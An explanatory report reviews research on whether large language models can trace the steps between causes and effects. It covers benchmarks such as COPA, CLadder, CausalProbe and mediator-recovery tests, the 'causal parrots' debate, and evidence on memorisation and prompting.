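# How well large language models trace the steps between a cause and its effect

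## Causes, effects and the steps between them

Mechanistic causal reasoning means working out the steps by which a cause brings about its effect. End-to-end causal judgment is the smaller task of saying whether one thing causes another, or how strongly, without giving the steps. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now score well on many tests of end-to-end judgment. Whether they can reason mechanistically is a separate question, and most of the work on it is recent.

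Climate change can cause flooding in more than one way. Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, give one example, in which climate change brings excessive rainfall and the rain causes floods. They add that another chain may run through drought. A long dry spell can bake soil so hard that it absorbs little water, and the next storm then runs off into rivers and streets. Both routes can operate in the same country, even in the same year. A model that answers "yes" when asked whether climate change causes flooding has not shown which route it would name, or whether it could name any.

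### The basic terms

A causal chain is a sequence of at least three events in which each causes the next, and each pair of consecutive events is a link. Climate change → drought → hardened soil → runoff → flooding has five events and four links. The explanation fails if any link is false. Drought, hardened soil and runoff are mediators, which are events or variables through which the cause acts on its effect.

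Many mechanisms branch, so researchers draw them as causal graphs, diagrams with events or variables as nodes and direct causal relations as arrows. A graph of the flooding example would have one path through rain and one through dry ground, meeting at the flood. Graphs can also show that two things rise together although neither causes the other. In an example from the *CausalFlip* benchmark (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026), arrows run from monsoon season to umbrella sales and to traffic jams, but no arrow connects the sales and the jams, so banning umbrellas would not reduce traffic. Graphs of real-world causes quickly become crowded. For *ClimateCause*, Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) extracted 874 cause-effect relations from 75 statements in a United Nations climate report, about a dozen per statement.

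An intervention sets a variable to some value from outside, to see what changes as a result. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if some past event had gone differently. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both with a patient who has a clot in a coronary artery. The question of what will happen if doctors carry out a procedure to reopen the artery concerns an intervention. The answer takes a short chain, in which the procedure clears the blockage and blood flows again. The question of whether less heart muscle would have died if staff had found the blockage at the first screening calls for a counterfactual. The blockage in fact went untreated for four hours, so whoever answers has to suppose it was found earlier and work out what would have followed.

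For each of 4,145 short passages, Li and colleagues prepared three questions, one about plain cause and effect, one about an intervention and one about a counterfactual. GPT-5 picked the right option out of five 93% of the time for plain causes, 82% for interventions and 72% for counterfactuals. Differences between texts cannot explain the drop, because all three kinds of question use the same passages. Part of the drop may still come from the answer key. Another language model drafted the intervention and counterfactual questions and their answers, and even after human checking, such answers are more open to dispute than a cause already in the passage.

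*Causal Mechanisms* (Johnson and Ahn, 2017) defines a mechanism as a system of physical parts or abstract variables that interact in predictable ways, so that its workings carry over to new situations. Mechanisms nest inside one another. For example, a driver on the phone hits a truck because the call distracted her and she missed a red light, and the same crash can be a middle step in explaining why traffic backed up on the motorway. There is no single correct level of detail, and a chain of three links may describe the same mechanism as a chain of nine, which makes chains hard to grade.

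AI researchers also use "mechanism" for what happens inside a neural network. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the network's components and how they interact to produce its output. This report covers reasoning about mechanisms in the world, such as those in soil and arteries, not those inside the network.

### Passing the test without the mechanism

People rarely spell out mechanisms. They skip the steps between a cause and its effect when they expect listeners to supply them, and Allein and colleagues note that this habit leaves gaps in the text language models learn from. A model's training text may state thousands of times that deforestation leads to soil loss, but only occasionally that roots hold soil in place. The model can answer "does deforestation cause soil loss?" correctly from the first statement alone.

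The form of a question can also give away its answer. CLadder, a widely used generator of causal test questions from 2023, produces yes/no items that describe a causal graph in words, list some probabilities, and ask, for example, whether doing one thing will make another more likely. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found that comparing the first two probabilities is enough to answer many of these items. They trained a random forest, a simple classifier that takes a vote among decision trees, on surface features of the questions, and it answered 87% correctly. When they deleted the causal graph and the background conditions, which a formal calculation needs, the accuracy of five leading language models fell by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they also removed essential probabilities, which made the answer impossible to calculate, the models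 still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

Clarke and colleagues think the models most likely picked up the generator's patterns from public copies of its output. Nobody outside the companies can check this for models whose training data are secret. Common sense may also explain some of the remaining score, since familiarity with a pair can help a model guess the answer. Under either explanation, the high scores depend little on the graph, so they are poor evidence that a model works through one.

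In CausalFlip, Wang and colleagues guard against this kind of shortcut by writing pairs of questions about the same three events, in nearly the same words but with opposite answers. Suppose X raises Y, and Y raises Z. One question is whether X causes Z directly, and the answer is no. The other is whether X raises Y, which in turn raises Z, and the answer is yes. The model trains on one question from each pair and is tested on the other, so a model that relies on the resemblance between them answers the test question incorrectly.

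### What the steps are good for

Someone who knows just that climate change causes flooding can only try to limit climate change. If they also know that it can cause floods by hardening the soil, they can protect the soil, for instance by keeping plants on it through the dry months. If the local floods come from the volume of rain instead, planting probably won't help much, and they can look at drains and embankments. They couldn't choose between these measures knowing only that climate change causes flooding.

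Knowing the mechanism also helps in predicting when the relation will fail. In *ClimateCause*, Allein and colleagues ask why 1.5°C of warming would bring more frequent floods in Africa but not in South America. In one statement in their data, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projects heavier rain and more flooding at that level of warming for most regions of Africa and Asia (high confidence), for North America (medium to high confidence) and for Europe (medium confidence). The statement does not list South America. A reader who knows the steps between warming and floods can look for one that is weak in a particular region, while a reader who knows only that warming leads to floods has to memorise the regions.

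Spelling out the steps between a cause and its effect also gives more ways to test a causal claim. Johnson and Ahn describe a medical study in which covering a wart with duct tape removed it in 85% of cases, against 60% for freezing. They expect many people to doubt this result because it is hard to see how tape could remove a wart. The researchers who ran the study proposed that the tape irritates the skin, the irritation stimulates the immune system, and the immune response wipes out the virus that caused the wart. If they are right, tape should fail when it doesn't irritate the skin or when the patient's immune system barely responds. If it worked in those cases, the proposed mechanism would be wrong even if tape does cure warts. Without these steps, the only way to test the claim that tape removes warts is to try it on more warts.

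The duct tape case also illustrates how persuasive a plausible chain can be. Ahn, Kalish and colleagues (1995), in *The role of covariation versus mechanism information in causal attribution*, reported four experiments that contradicted the older view in psychology that people find causes through covariation, by noticing which things occur together more often than chance would allow. In three of them, participants said what they would want to know to explain an event, such as John's accident on Route 7 the day before. They tended to ask whether John was drunk or the car had a fault, and seldom whether other people had crashed that night. The fourth experiment compared pieces of evidence matched for how much covariation they implied, such as "John does not know how to drive" and a statement that John is much more likely than other people to have an accident. Participants gave significantly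 more weight to the evidence that contained a mechanism.

Later work has narrowed the finding. *Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information* (Vasil and Lombrozo, 2022) reports five experiments with 1,730 participants, which found that both kinds of information affect people's judgments. Mechanism matters more, and covariation less, when people judge an explanation ("she switched careers because of the pandemic") than when they judge how strongly one thing caused the other. People who ask a chatbot a "why" question also want an explanation, so they are likely to believe a fluent causal chain whether or not its links are true.

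### A short history of the tests

The early tests were multiple choice. Each question in *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*, a set of 1,000 published by Gordon and colleagues in 2011, gives a premise and two alternatives, and the task is to pick the likelier cause or effect. In one, the premise is that a man broke his toe, and the possible causes are that he got a hole in his sock or that he dropped a hammer on his foot. Guessing yields 50%. In *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019), a language model called RoBERTa scored 59.6% after training on the alternatives without the premises, because some common words appeared more often in right answers than in wrong ones. Another model, BERT, relied on such cues, scoring 84% where they helped and 72% where they did not. But when the researchers balanced the cues in the training questions, BERT's overall score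 fell only from 76.5% to 74.5%, so it had also learned something about the task. In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Claude 3, now an old model, scored 99.1% on COPA, which leaves almost no room for improvement.

In 2022 two datasets moved on to written explanations. *e-CARE* (Du, Ding and colleagues, 2022) attaches a reason to each of some 21,000 two-choice questions. For example, Tom's fingers burn when he holds a copper block over a fire, because copper conducts heat well. Judges accepted 20% of the explanations GPT-2 wrote, compared with 89.5% of the human ones. *WikiWhy* (Ho, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) contains more than 9,000 "why" questions from Wikipedia, each with statements that explain how the cause leads to the effect. GPT-3 explained 66% of a sample satisfactorily when it was given both cause and effect, and 14% when it had to find the cause itself.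 Often it just restated the pair as "B because A". Both models are long out of date, and their scores are no guide to present ones. An e-CARE explanation is usually one general fact, and a WikiWhy explanation averages one and a half statements, so neither dataset does much to test whether a model makes mistakes in the middle of a long chain. Later researchers therefore had models produce or recover whole chains.

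### Four designs in current use

In one design, the model receives a cause and an effect, such as climate change and flooding, and writes the steps between them. Nine models did this for a 2025 study by Allein and colleagues. This design is the closest match to what a user wants from a "how" question, but the model can recite steps it saw in training. Feng and Rudzicz (2025), in *CausalLink*, count explaining a mechanism among the abilities that require only retrieving facts. That seems right for textbook mechanisms, but less obvious when nobody has written down the middle steps together.

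One way to test causal reasoning without recall is to state the mechanism in the prompt and have the model reason from it. The mechanism may be invented or contradict common knowledge. For example, a prompt might state that floods in a certain valley happen only when drought has hardened the soil, then ask how a mild, damp year will affect the number of floods. A model that relies on the usual association between wet weather and floods will wrongly predict more of them. Success shows that the model can use a mechanism, but not that it would have come up with one.

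In the third design, the model has to recover a known path from data. The tester holds a reference path, the chain or graph that counts as the correct mechanism, and gives the model measurements, records or the chance to run its own interventions. The tester then compares the model's path with the reference path, event by event and link by link. CausalLink comes close to this design. Geometric shapes move or stand still according to a hidden causal graph, and the model can set a shape moving or hold it in place and watch what the others do. But the final question is a yes-or-no one about whether one shape's movement causes another's, so the model can answer correctly by guessing.

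In the remaining design, the tester changes one of the model's stated steps and checks whether the answer changes. Suppose a model has written that drought hardened the soil, that the rain ran off, and that flooding followed. The tester changes the first step so that the soil stays loose and absorbent, and lets the model finish from there. If it still concludes that the rain ran off and the valley flooded, the step about the soil probably did not affect the answer. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) takes its title from the question behind this design, which is whether the steps a model states are the ones that determined its answer. This property is called faithfulness. A chain can be accurate about soil and rain and still be unfaithful if the model would have given the same answer without it.

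## The view that models repeat associations learned from text

The most sceptical reading of the tests is that a language model answers causal questions by repeating what it has read. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) named this view and stated it most fully. Its main example is that air gets colder with altitude. A scientist can discover this by recording temperatures at many heights and working out which variable depends on which, while a language model can pick it up from an encyclopedia article and repeat it without being able to derive it.

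### The causal parrot argument

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A language model learns from text. It takes no measurements and carries out no interventions.
2. Observations alone cannot settle what causes what. Some causal assumption has to come from outside the data.
3. Nothing in the design of a language model supplies such assumptions.
4. Models nevertheless answer some causal questions correctly.
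5. Their training text contains many causal facts that other people have already worked out, along with the questions those facts answer.
6. So a model that answers a causal question correctly is reproducing a fact from its training text, and it cannot be relied on for causal facts that the text lacks.

The second premise rests on the causal hierarchy theorem, a mathematical result showing that observational data alone generally can't determine what an intervention would do. For example, countries that eat more chocolate per head also have more Nobel laureates per head, with a correlation of 0.79. Chocolate might produce laureates, or wealth might produce both, and the figures fit either explanation. The two explanations predict different results if a government handed out free chocolate, but the figures don't cover that case. However, an article can state that wealth explains the pattern,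 and a model that has read it can correctly answer, without an experiment, that free chocolate would not produce more laureates. Zečević and colleagues call this a loophole in the theorem, because the model's training text already contains the causal assumptions.

If text can supply causal assumptions, the theorem no longer prevents a model from reasoning with them as well as repeating them. For example, if one training text states that drought hardens soil and another states that hard soil sheds rain, the model has the premises to conclude that drought can increase runoff, even if no text states this. Experiments are needed to test whether models do this. Zečević and colleagues offer their conclusion as a conjecture. Proving it would require identifying where the causal facts in the training data came from, which they consider close to impossible.

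Experiments by Zečević and colleagues gave this view mixed support. They put twenty questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C does A cause C?" to three models of the time, with chains of up to ten events. GPT-3 scored 45%, Luminous 50% and OPT 20%, while answering "yes" every time would have scored 75%. The newer GPT-4 answered all twenty correctly. The researchers suspected that it had been trained on their questions, since an earlier version of the paper was already online. But GPT-4 also correctly answered all 15 questions about shorter chains, some of which used made-up words such as "Quab" and "Blaong", once the prompt included a few worked examples. It could not have learned facts about those words from its training text. It may have been following a template, but applying one to new content is close to what most people would call reasoning.

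### Retrieving a cause and working one out

In *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chi, Li and colleagues divide causal reasoning into two levels. Level 1 is retrieving causal knowledge from the prompt or the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Level 2 is using such knowledge to deduce causal relations, including ones that are new to the model. Chi and colleagues argue that language models reach only level 1. One reason they give is that a model learns to predict each word from the words before it, and sentences often do not present events in the order they happened. In "the school closed because of the rain", the effect comes first. This reason is weak on its own, because a model trained on many phrasings of the same fact can still learn which event is the cause, as Chi and colleagues partly concede.

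Their benchmark, CausalProbe 2024, is based on articles that the BBC and the Guardian published between 1 January and 29 April 2024. The four models they tested could not have read these articles, because the models' training data ended between September 2021 and August 2023. GPT-3.5 turned the articles into two sets of 3,461 multiple-choice questions, one easy and one hard. For the hard set, it also invented false cause-effect pairs to serve as wrong options. Each question comes with a short background passage. The table compares the models' scores on CausalProbe 2024 with those on two older benchmarks, in per cent.

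| Model | COPA | e-CARE | CausalProbe, easy | CausalProbe, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2 | 68.4 | 61.6 | 56.5 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 93.7 | 77.8 | 71.5 | 65.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94.8 | 81.4 | 73.2 | 67.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 99.1 | 86.1 | 75.8 | 69.2 |

Every model did worse on the news questions, and Claude 3 Opus, the best of them, had the largest drop in score. But the benchmarks differ in more than age, because some of the new questions are hard or badly made. Seventeen volunteers with at least a master's degree averaged only 87% on a sample of 20 from the hard set. Volunteers then checked 260 of the hard questions and kept 232. Claude scored 73% on those, so bad questions explain only a small part of its drop.

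A model that reasons well might also fail because it lacks a fact. The background passages should guard against this, and the models did score higher with them. But if a passage states the cause, picking it out is retrieval from the prompt, which is level 1 by Chi and colleagues' definition. A wrong answer then comes from misreading the passage and isn't evidence about level 2. If the passage doesn't state the cause, the model may still lack a fact it needs. The test therefore can't separate the two levels cleanly. It also leaves out mediators by design, so it doesn't measure whether models can trace the steps between a cause and its effect.

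There is also some doubt about how unfamiliar the questions were, because an article about a new event can resemble many about old ones, as Chi and colleagues acknowledge. They checked the two LLaMA models with a statistical method which assumes that unseen text contains more words to which the model assigns a low probability. The news questions contained fewer of these words than the old benchmarks did. Chi and colleagues took this as a sign that the questions were new, but under the method's assumption it seems to suggest the opposite. The publication dates are better evidence that the models had not seen the questions.

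### Why the steps are rarer than the pair

Reporting bias is the mismatch between how often things happen and how often text mentions them. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) explains that writers take common-sense facts for granted and discuss unusual events at length, so text underrepresents likely events. Writers also rarely state obvious causal links. *iReason* (2021) gives the example that washing a car makes it clean.

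This bias should affect mechanisms more than cause-effect pairs. Writers state a pair such as deforestation and soil loss because some readers don't know about the connection or need persuading. Stating the pair takes one sentence, but explaining the chain behind it takes a sentence for each link, and writers can omit any link that readers can supply. If writers included each of four links half the time, independently of the others, only one text in sixteen would contain the whole chain.

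Textbooks spell out some mechanisms, such as how copper conducts heat, because students are there to learn the steps. The gaps should be widest for everyday steps and for chains that cross from one subject into another, which few authors write out in full. Larger models also perform better where coverage is thin. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models for the typical colours of objects, which writers seldom state, and concluded that very large models can overcome some types of reporting bias. This result may not extend to mechanisms, because a colour is a single fact and a mechanism requires several in the right order.

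### What the view predicts

If models repeat associations learned from text, they should sometimes reverse cause and effect. The words for a cause and its effect appear together regardless of which causes which, so a model that relies on this pattern may accept that runoff hardens soil, when it is hard soil that causes runoff. Its answers should also depend on wording, since a rephrased question may resemble different passages in the training text. Zečević and colleagues found that GPT-3's causal graphs changed when they rephrased the question.

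The view also predicts that models will fail on unfamiliar mechanisms, such as one that makes a valley flood only after drought. And because text often mentions a cause and its effect together but rarely gives the steps between them, models should often give correct answers with wrong steps. For example, a model might correctly say that deforestation causes soil loss but explain it with steps that sound scientific and are false.

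Some of these predictions would be stronger evidence than others. People also confuse cause with effect and respond to wording, and a model with real but patchy knowledge would make the same mistakes. Wrong steps behind a right answer could also come from a gap in knowledge. Failure on an unfamiliar mechanism is stronger evidence if the prompt contains everything needed to get it right, because neither missing facts nor what the training text happened to include could then explain the failure.

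### Objections and re-tests

People also learn most mechanisms from text and teachers. Few of those who know that smoking causes cancer have studied any patients, and Zečević and colleagues grant that people simply recall that it is colder at higher altitudes. They reply that knowing a fact is different from understanding it, and that someone who only knows it can neither justify it nor extend it to new cases. That is reasonable, but it means that learning from text is a defect only if the model cannot go beyond the sentences it learned from.

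Models now write and run code to analyse data, so the premise that they take no measurements is also out of date. *CausalDS* (2026) tests their causal reasoning in this kind of work, and GPT-6 ranked first with a pass rate of 96.1%. A model with statistical tools and a new dataset can find a relation that no text contains.

*Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) objects that the debate about parrots treats causality as a set of facts and overlooks formal causal reasoning, which uses rules to infer causes from correlations. Suppose there are no hidden variables, and A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other. If C caused both, or if one affected the other through C, A and B would normally be correlated too. So A and B must both be causes of C. Knowledge of the world doesn't help here, because the letters don't stand for anything. The Corr2Cause benchmark contains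 more than 200,000 problems of this kind. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, do far better on it than earlier models, with no extra training for the task. A model that could only recite causal facts would not improve in this way.

A model that scores well on a public benchmark may only have learned the benchmark's patterns. Clarke and colleagues suspect that this explains the high scores on CLadder, so they tested four open models that had probably never seen it. The models began at 52% to 64%, little better than guessing. After training on 2,000 CLadder questions, all four scored above 80%, and after 16,000 they scored above 94%. The largest had about ten times as many parameters as the smallest, yet the models improved at about the same rate, which would be odd if they were learning to reason.

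Clarke and colleagues also gave leading models CounterBench, a newer set of counterfactual questions with abstract names, and every one scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than chance. This result is hard to interpret because the simple classifier they had trained on CLadder scored 79% on CounterBench, so shortcuts were available that the leading models didn't use. Since GPT-5 does far better than chance on METER's counterfactual questions, something peculiar to CounterBench may partly explain the low scores.

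In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) replaced familiar words in existing questions. In CLadder, they changed "smoking" to X1 and "cancer" to X2 but kept the numbers, so calculating the answer should give the same result as before. On questions about interventions, the average score of nine large open-weight models fell from 64.2% to 57.5%, where chance is 50%. Scores on e-CARE fell by 18 points, but there Yu and Zhou replaced every noun. Hardly anyone could answer a question about why Tom's fingers burn without the words "copper" and "fire", so the e-CARE result shows only that models use what they know about the things named in a question.

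The CLadder result is fairer but also has problems. Some questions were garbled, such as one asking whether "X3 a sister" will increase the chance of something. The models also had to answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, which does reason first, lost only 3.2 points, although about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer. Yu and Zhou tested no closed models. Their results fit the parrot view best for models that answer immediately, which most leading models no longer have to do.

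In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) used causal graphs from real research rather than puzzles with letters. They first showed that GPT-4 had memorised several standard graphs. Given only a dataset's name and list of variables, it reproduced every arrow in three small graphs that researchers have used since the 1990s. They then tested a model on four graphs that experts had published after its training data ended. They scored each answer by F1, which combines the share of proposed links that are right with the share of true links found, and has a maximum of 1. The model scored 0.93 on Asia, one of the old graphs, and 0.54 on a new graph of Alzheimer's disease of about the same size. A perfect score on the new graph was unlikely because the five experts who built it disagreed, and it includes any link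 that two of them accepted.

The scores are low but uneven. On a new graph of how COVID-19 affects the lungs, 90% of the links the model proposed were correct, but it found only 45% of the links in the graph. For the best statistical method, which worked from simulated data, 44% of the proposed links were correct, and it found 20% of those in the graph. The model could not have copied the graph, but it had probably read about many of the links separately, as established medicine. Srivastava and colleagues point out that even pure recall could save scientists time by filling in the known part of a graph before they work on the unknown part.

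## The view that models hold usable knowledge of mechanisms

Opponents of the parrot view agree that models learn about causes by reading, but consider this an advantage. As Srivastava and colleagues note, data alone can't show which of two related variables is the cause. For example, a table of altitudes and temperatures doesn't rule out the possibility that low temperatures cause high altitudes. Statisticians can sometimes determine the direction by making extra assumptions, but anyone who reads the column headings can immediately tell that altitude affects temperature.

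Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, had models work out from the names of two variables which one causes the other. Methods that use only numerical data cannot draw on knowledge of what the variables are. Sheth, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2024), in *Hypothesizing Missing Causal Variables with LLMs*, describe the models' results as state of the art. Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*, also thought models could answer causal questions from existing knowledge, like several domain experts combined, but could not yet discover new knowledge or guide high-stakes decisions precisely.

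On this view, a model's knowledge is usable, wherever it came from, if the model can apply it to a case that its training text does not spell out. For instance, the model might pick the step that fits between a particular cause and effect.

### Filling a gap in a causal graph

A model can know which of two variables is the cause without knowing the steps between them. In *Context-Aware Reasoning On Parametric Knowledge for Inferring Causal Variables*, Sheth, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2025) tested knowledge of these steps by removing variables from existing causal graphs and asking models what belonged in the gaps. They used eight graphs, from a five-variable one about lung cancer to a 37-variable one about monitoring patients in intensive care. The seven models included GPT-4o, GPT-4 and several small open ones.

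The easiest version of the test was multiple choice, with weather, book sales and movie ratings as the wrong options. GPT-4 answered every question correctly on most graphs, but recognizing that a graph was about medicine was enough to rule out the wrong options. A harder version removed two variables from the graph and offered both as options. In the hardest version, the model was given no options and made five suggestions.

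One example uses Asia, a small graph about lung disease from 1988. The prompt lists the arrows as sentences, with one variable replaced by x. Smoking causes x, and x causes "individual has either tuberculosis or lung cancer". The model's first answer, lung cancer, was the correct mediator, followed by chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, emphysema, pneumonia and asthma. But the prompt makes this answer easy to infer, because tuberculosis already has its own arrow to "either tuberculosis or lung cancer". The model also misread the link from lung cancer to that variable, explaining that lung cancer "can lead to tuberculosis or other lung diseases". The arrow is there because someone with lung cancer has, by definition, either tuberculosis or lung cancer.

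In another example, the missing variable was a visit to Asia, which causes tuberculosis in this graph. The model suggested HIV/AIDS, chronic respiratory conditions, pneumonia, asbestos and silicosis. None of these matches the missing variable, although HIV and silicosis do raise the risk of tuberculosis.

Sheth and colleagues scored the best of the five suggestions by semantic similarity, with 1 as the highest score. A separate model measured similarity by turning each phrase into a list of numbers, with similar lists for phrases with similar meanings. GPT-4o and GPT-4 averaged about 0.5, and the small models between 0.42 and 0.46. A score of 0.5 is better than it sounds, because "shortness of breath" scores only 0.57 against "dyspnea laboured breathing", which means the same thing, while "income level" scores 0.30 against "employee or self-employed", which it does not match. As a check,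 GPT-4 also rated the answers, and gave both GPT-4o's answers and its own about 0.75 out of 1. Its ratings broadly agreed with those of two human raters on three of the graphs.

Models did better on mediators than on variables at the start or end of a graph. This is hard to explain on the parrot view, since writers tend to leave out the middle steps. But a mediator has arrows on both sides, so the prompt contains more clues to it. On the intensive-care graph, GPT-4's similarity score rose with the number of arrows attached to the missing variable. These clues may therefore explain the result better than any special knowledge of mechanisms.

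### Asking for several mediators in order

Sheth and colleagues then removed up to ten mediators at once and asked models to suggest them one at a time. After each round, they added to the graph the suggestion with the highest similarity score, as a substitute for having an expert choose the most plausible one.

They also tested whether the order of the questions mattered by ranking mediators by influence, which is the size of the indirect effect divided by the size of the direct effect. Suppose smoking raises the risk of breathlessness by 10 percentage points in people without bronchitis, and bronchitis raises it by 30 points in non-smokers. The direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is 30, so bronchitis has an influence score of 3.

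The table gives the similarity scores when the order was random. The figures in brackets show the gain from asking for the most influential mediators first instead of last, as a share of the score.

| Graph | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | Mixtral | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia (lung disease) | 0.55 (0.00) | 0.49 (+0.04) | 0.87 (+0.01) | 0.61 (−0.02) |
| Child (childhood illness) | 0.48 (+0.10) | 0.39 (+0.16) | 0.50 (+0.18) | 0.54 (+0.17) |
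| Insurance (cars) | 0.51 (+0.08) | 0.52 (+0.14) | 0.48 (+0.15) | 0.47 (+0.19) |
| Alarm (intensive care) | 0.62 (+0.01) | 0.60 (−0.07) | 0.52 (+0.13) | 0.51 (+0.20) |

Scores did not drop much even when several variables were missing. Starting with the most influential mediators usually helped on the larger graphs, though it helped GPT-4o least. A scientist could rarely copy this procedure exactly, because calculating a mediator's influence requires knowing what the mediator is.

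### Which stage of a counterfactual fails

Naming a mediator is only one part of using a mechanism. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits counterfactual reasoning into four stages and tests each separately. It illustrates the stages with a student from a low-income family who had no tutoring, studied five hours a week and scored 78 in an exam. The task is to work out what the student would have scored with tutoring.

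1. Name the variables. Tutoring is the cause (X), study time the mediator (M), the exam score the outcome (Y), and family income a background factor (Z).
2. Draw the graph. Tutoring affects the score directly and through study time, and income affects both tutoring and the score.
3. Identify the intervention, which changes "no tutoring" to "tutoring".
4. Work out the new study time, and from that the new score.

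If M = f(X, Z) and Y = g(X, M, Z), the answer to the last stage is g(x′, f(x′, z), z), where x′ is the changed value of X and z is the student's actual background. In the example, study time rises to nine hours and the score rises to 85. Keeping study time at five hours would leave out the effect that X has on the score through study time.

Yang and colleagues ran seven models on 11 datasets of text, images, mathematics and code. At each stage they gave the models the correct answers to the earlier stages, so mistakes could not carry over. The models mostly scored above 0.9 (F1) at drawing the graph, but this was easy because the graphs follow a standard pattern and the models already had the variables. They also usually identified the intervention, which the question states. Most errors came in the first and last stages. The table gives F1 scores for three of the models, averaged over the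 datasets and multiplied by 100.

| Model | Naming the cause | Naming the mediator | Naming the outcome | Inferring the new mediator | Inferring the new outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78 | 74 | 80 | 83 | 77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 59 | 68 | 66 | 59 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77 | 72 | 78 | 56 | 49 |

All three models were worst at naming the mediator in the first stage, as one would expect if the text rarely states it. Yang and colleagues conclude that models lack the capacity to reason over causal chains even when they have the graph. That conclusion fits Llama 4 Scout better than GPT-5, which was better at inferring how the mediator would change than at naming it. Some of GPT-5's errors also have little to do with causes. It scored 88 for the new outcome on a set of plain-text "what if" questions, but 70 on a set that pairs text with images.

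The answer key may explain some of the models' errors on mediators. In one item, a person running a marathon collapses, and the expected mediator is dehydration. When Yang and colleagues had models explore several lines of reasoning, the models answered "overexertion" or "lack of training", and both were marked wrong. Lack of training comes before the race, so it is a poor mediator, but overexertion seems at least as good an answer as dehydration, since the sentence mentions neither.

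### What the view predicts

If models hold knowledge that they don't always use, better prompts, added context or a stronger model should reduce their failures. Stronger models should also do better under the parrot view, since they have memorised more. Better prompts are a fairer test because they add no facts, so they can't help a model name a mediator it knows nothing about.

The evidence mostly supports this view. Yang and colleagues found that asking four models to reason step by step raised their scores for naming mediators by 3.5 to 8.3 points on six datasets. On the plain-text questions, better prompting on mediators and outcomes also raised GPT-5's score for the final outcome by 6.2 points, while tools that pick out the variables stated in the text added only 1.8, so the unstated middle step was the larger obstacle. Using both raised the score by 9.0 points. Sheth and colleagues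 found that GPT-4's similarity scores were 0.06 to 0.07 higher on each of four graphs when they asked for mediators one at a time instead of all at once, though some of that gain may come from their choosing the best suggestion after each round.

Repeating a question can also separate knowledge from guesswork. Lyu, Turcan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and LLM priors*, note that an unsure model may choose the first option. They therefore asked about the direction of each link several times, with the options in both orders, and kept only the answers that stayed the same. They combined these answers with statistical tests, and the combined method was substantially more accurate than existing methods across 13 benchmarks.

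Adding context helped less. When Sheth and colleagues gave Mixtral a description of a graph's subject, its similarity scores on open questions never rose by more than 0.03, probably because the names of the remaining variables already made the subject clear.

GPT-5 was far ahead of Llama 4 Scout at inferring outcomes, but only slightly ahead at naming mediators. Knowledge of real mechanisms doesn't help in CausalLink's world of moving shapes, where the mechanisms are new to the model. Feng and Rudzicz found that GPT-4o answered 90% of questions correctly with two or three shapes, but did worse than random guessing as they added more. GPT-4o is an old model, so its scores are weak evidence about current ones. Still, a model that knows many mechanisms may be poor at working out a new one by experiment.

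### Memorised graphs

GPT-4 and GPT-4o could list the variables of six of the eight graphs that Sheth and colleagues used, so the test may have measured memory of those graphs. When the researchers told GPT-4 that the graphs came from a well-known public collection, its similarity score rose from 0.49 to 0.60 on the lung-cancer graph and from 0.36 to 0.52 on the childhood-illness graph. They take this as a sign that the first answers weren't simply recited. The increase shows that GPT-4 had more to recall, but not how much of its first answers came from memory.

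Graphs that GPT-4 could not recall are better evidence. It could not list any of the variables in a graph about the legal system, yet it scored 0.55 on that graph, slightly above its average. It scored 0.51 on part of a graph about nerve pain that people can obtain only by running a script. So it could suggest reasonable variables for a graph without having memorised it.

Newer models have also memorised some of the standard graphs. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), gpt-5-nano reproduced the Asia graph almost perfectly from its name. It gave 15 arrows for another graph, two of them correct, and no arrows for the intensive-care graph. Larger models than gpt-5-nano may have memorised more. *DMCD* (2026) reports that its model could not complete sentences from the papers behind its benchmarks. This is weak evidence against memorisation, since a model can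 have memorised a paper's graph without its wording.

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) avoids the problem by building new graphs at random from cause-effect pairs found on the web. A model may have read about any single link, but it is very unlikely to have seen the whole graph. This suits the dispute well, because both sides agree that models can recall links but disagree about whether models can combine them.

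### A plausible mediator may be the wrong one

A model asked what lies between smoking and breathlessness might suggest chronic bronchitis, emphysema, asthma or pneumonia. All are plausible, but in a particular group of patients most of the effect may run through one of them. Finding out which one takes data, for instance on whether smokers without emphysema are still more breathless than non-smokers without it. Sheth and colleagues gave models all the arrows around the missing variable, so their test did not cover whether the effect ran through the mediator. They recommend using models, under expert supervision, to suggest variables before scientists collect data.

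*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) would limit models to a supporting role, with no part in deciding which causal links to accept. Srivastava and colleagues, including Amit Sharma, who co-authored the 2023 paper by Kıcıman and colleagues, let a model influence that decision. They used its proposed graph as the starting assumption for a standard statistical method. On the new Alzheimer's graph, the combination reached an F1 of 0.67, higher than the model alone (0.54) or the statistical method alone.

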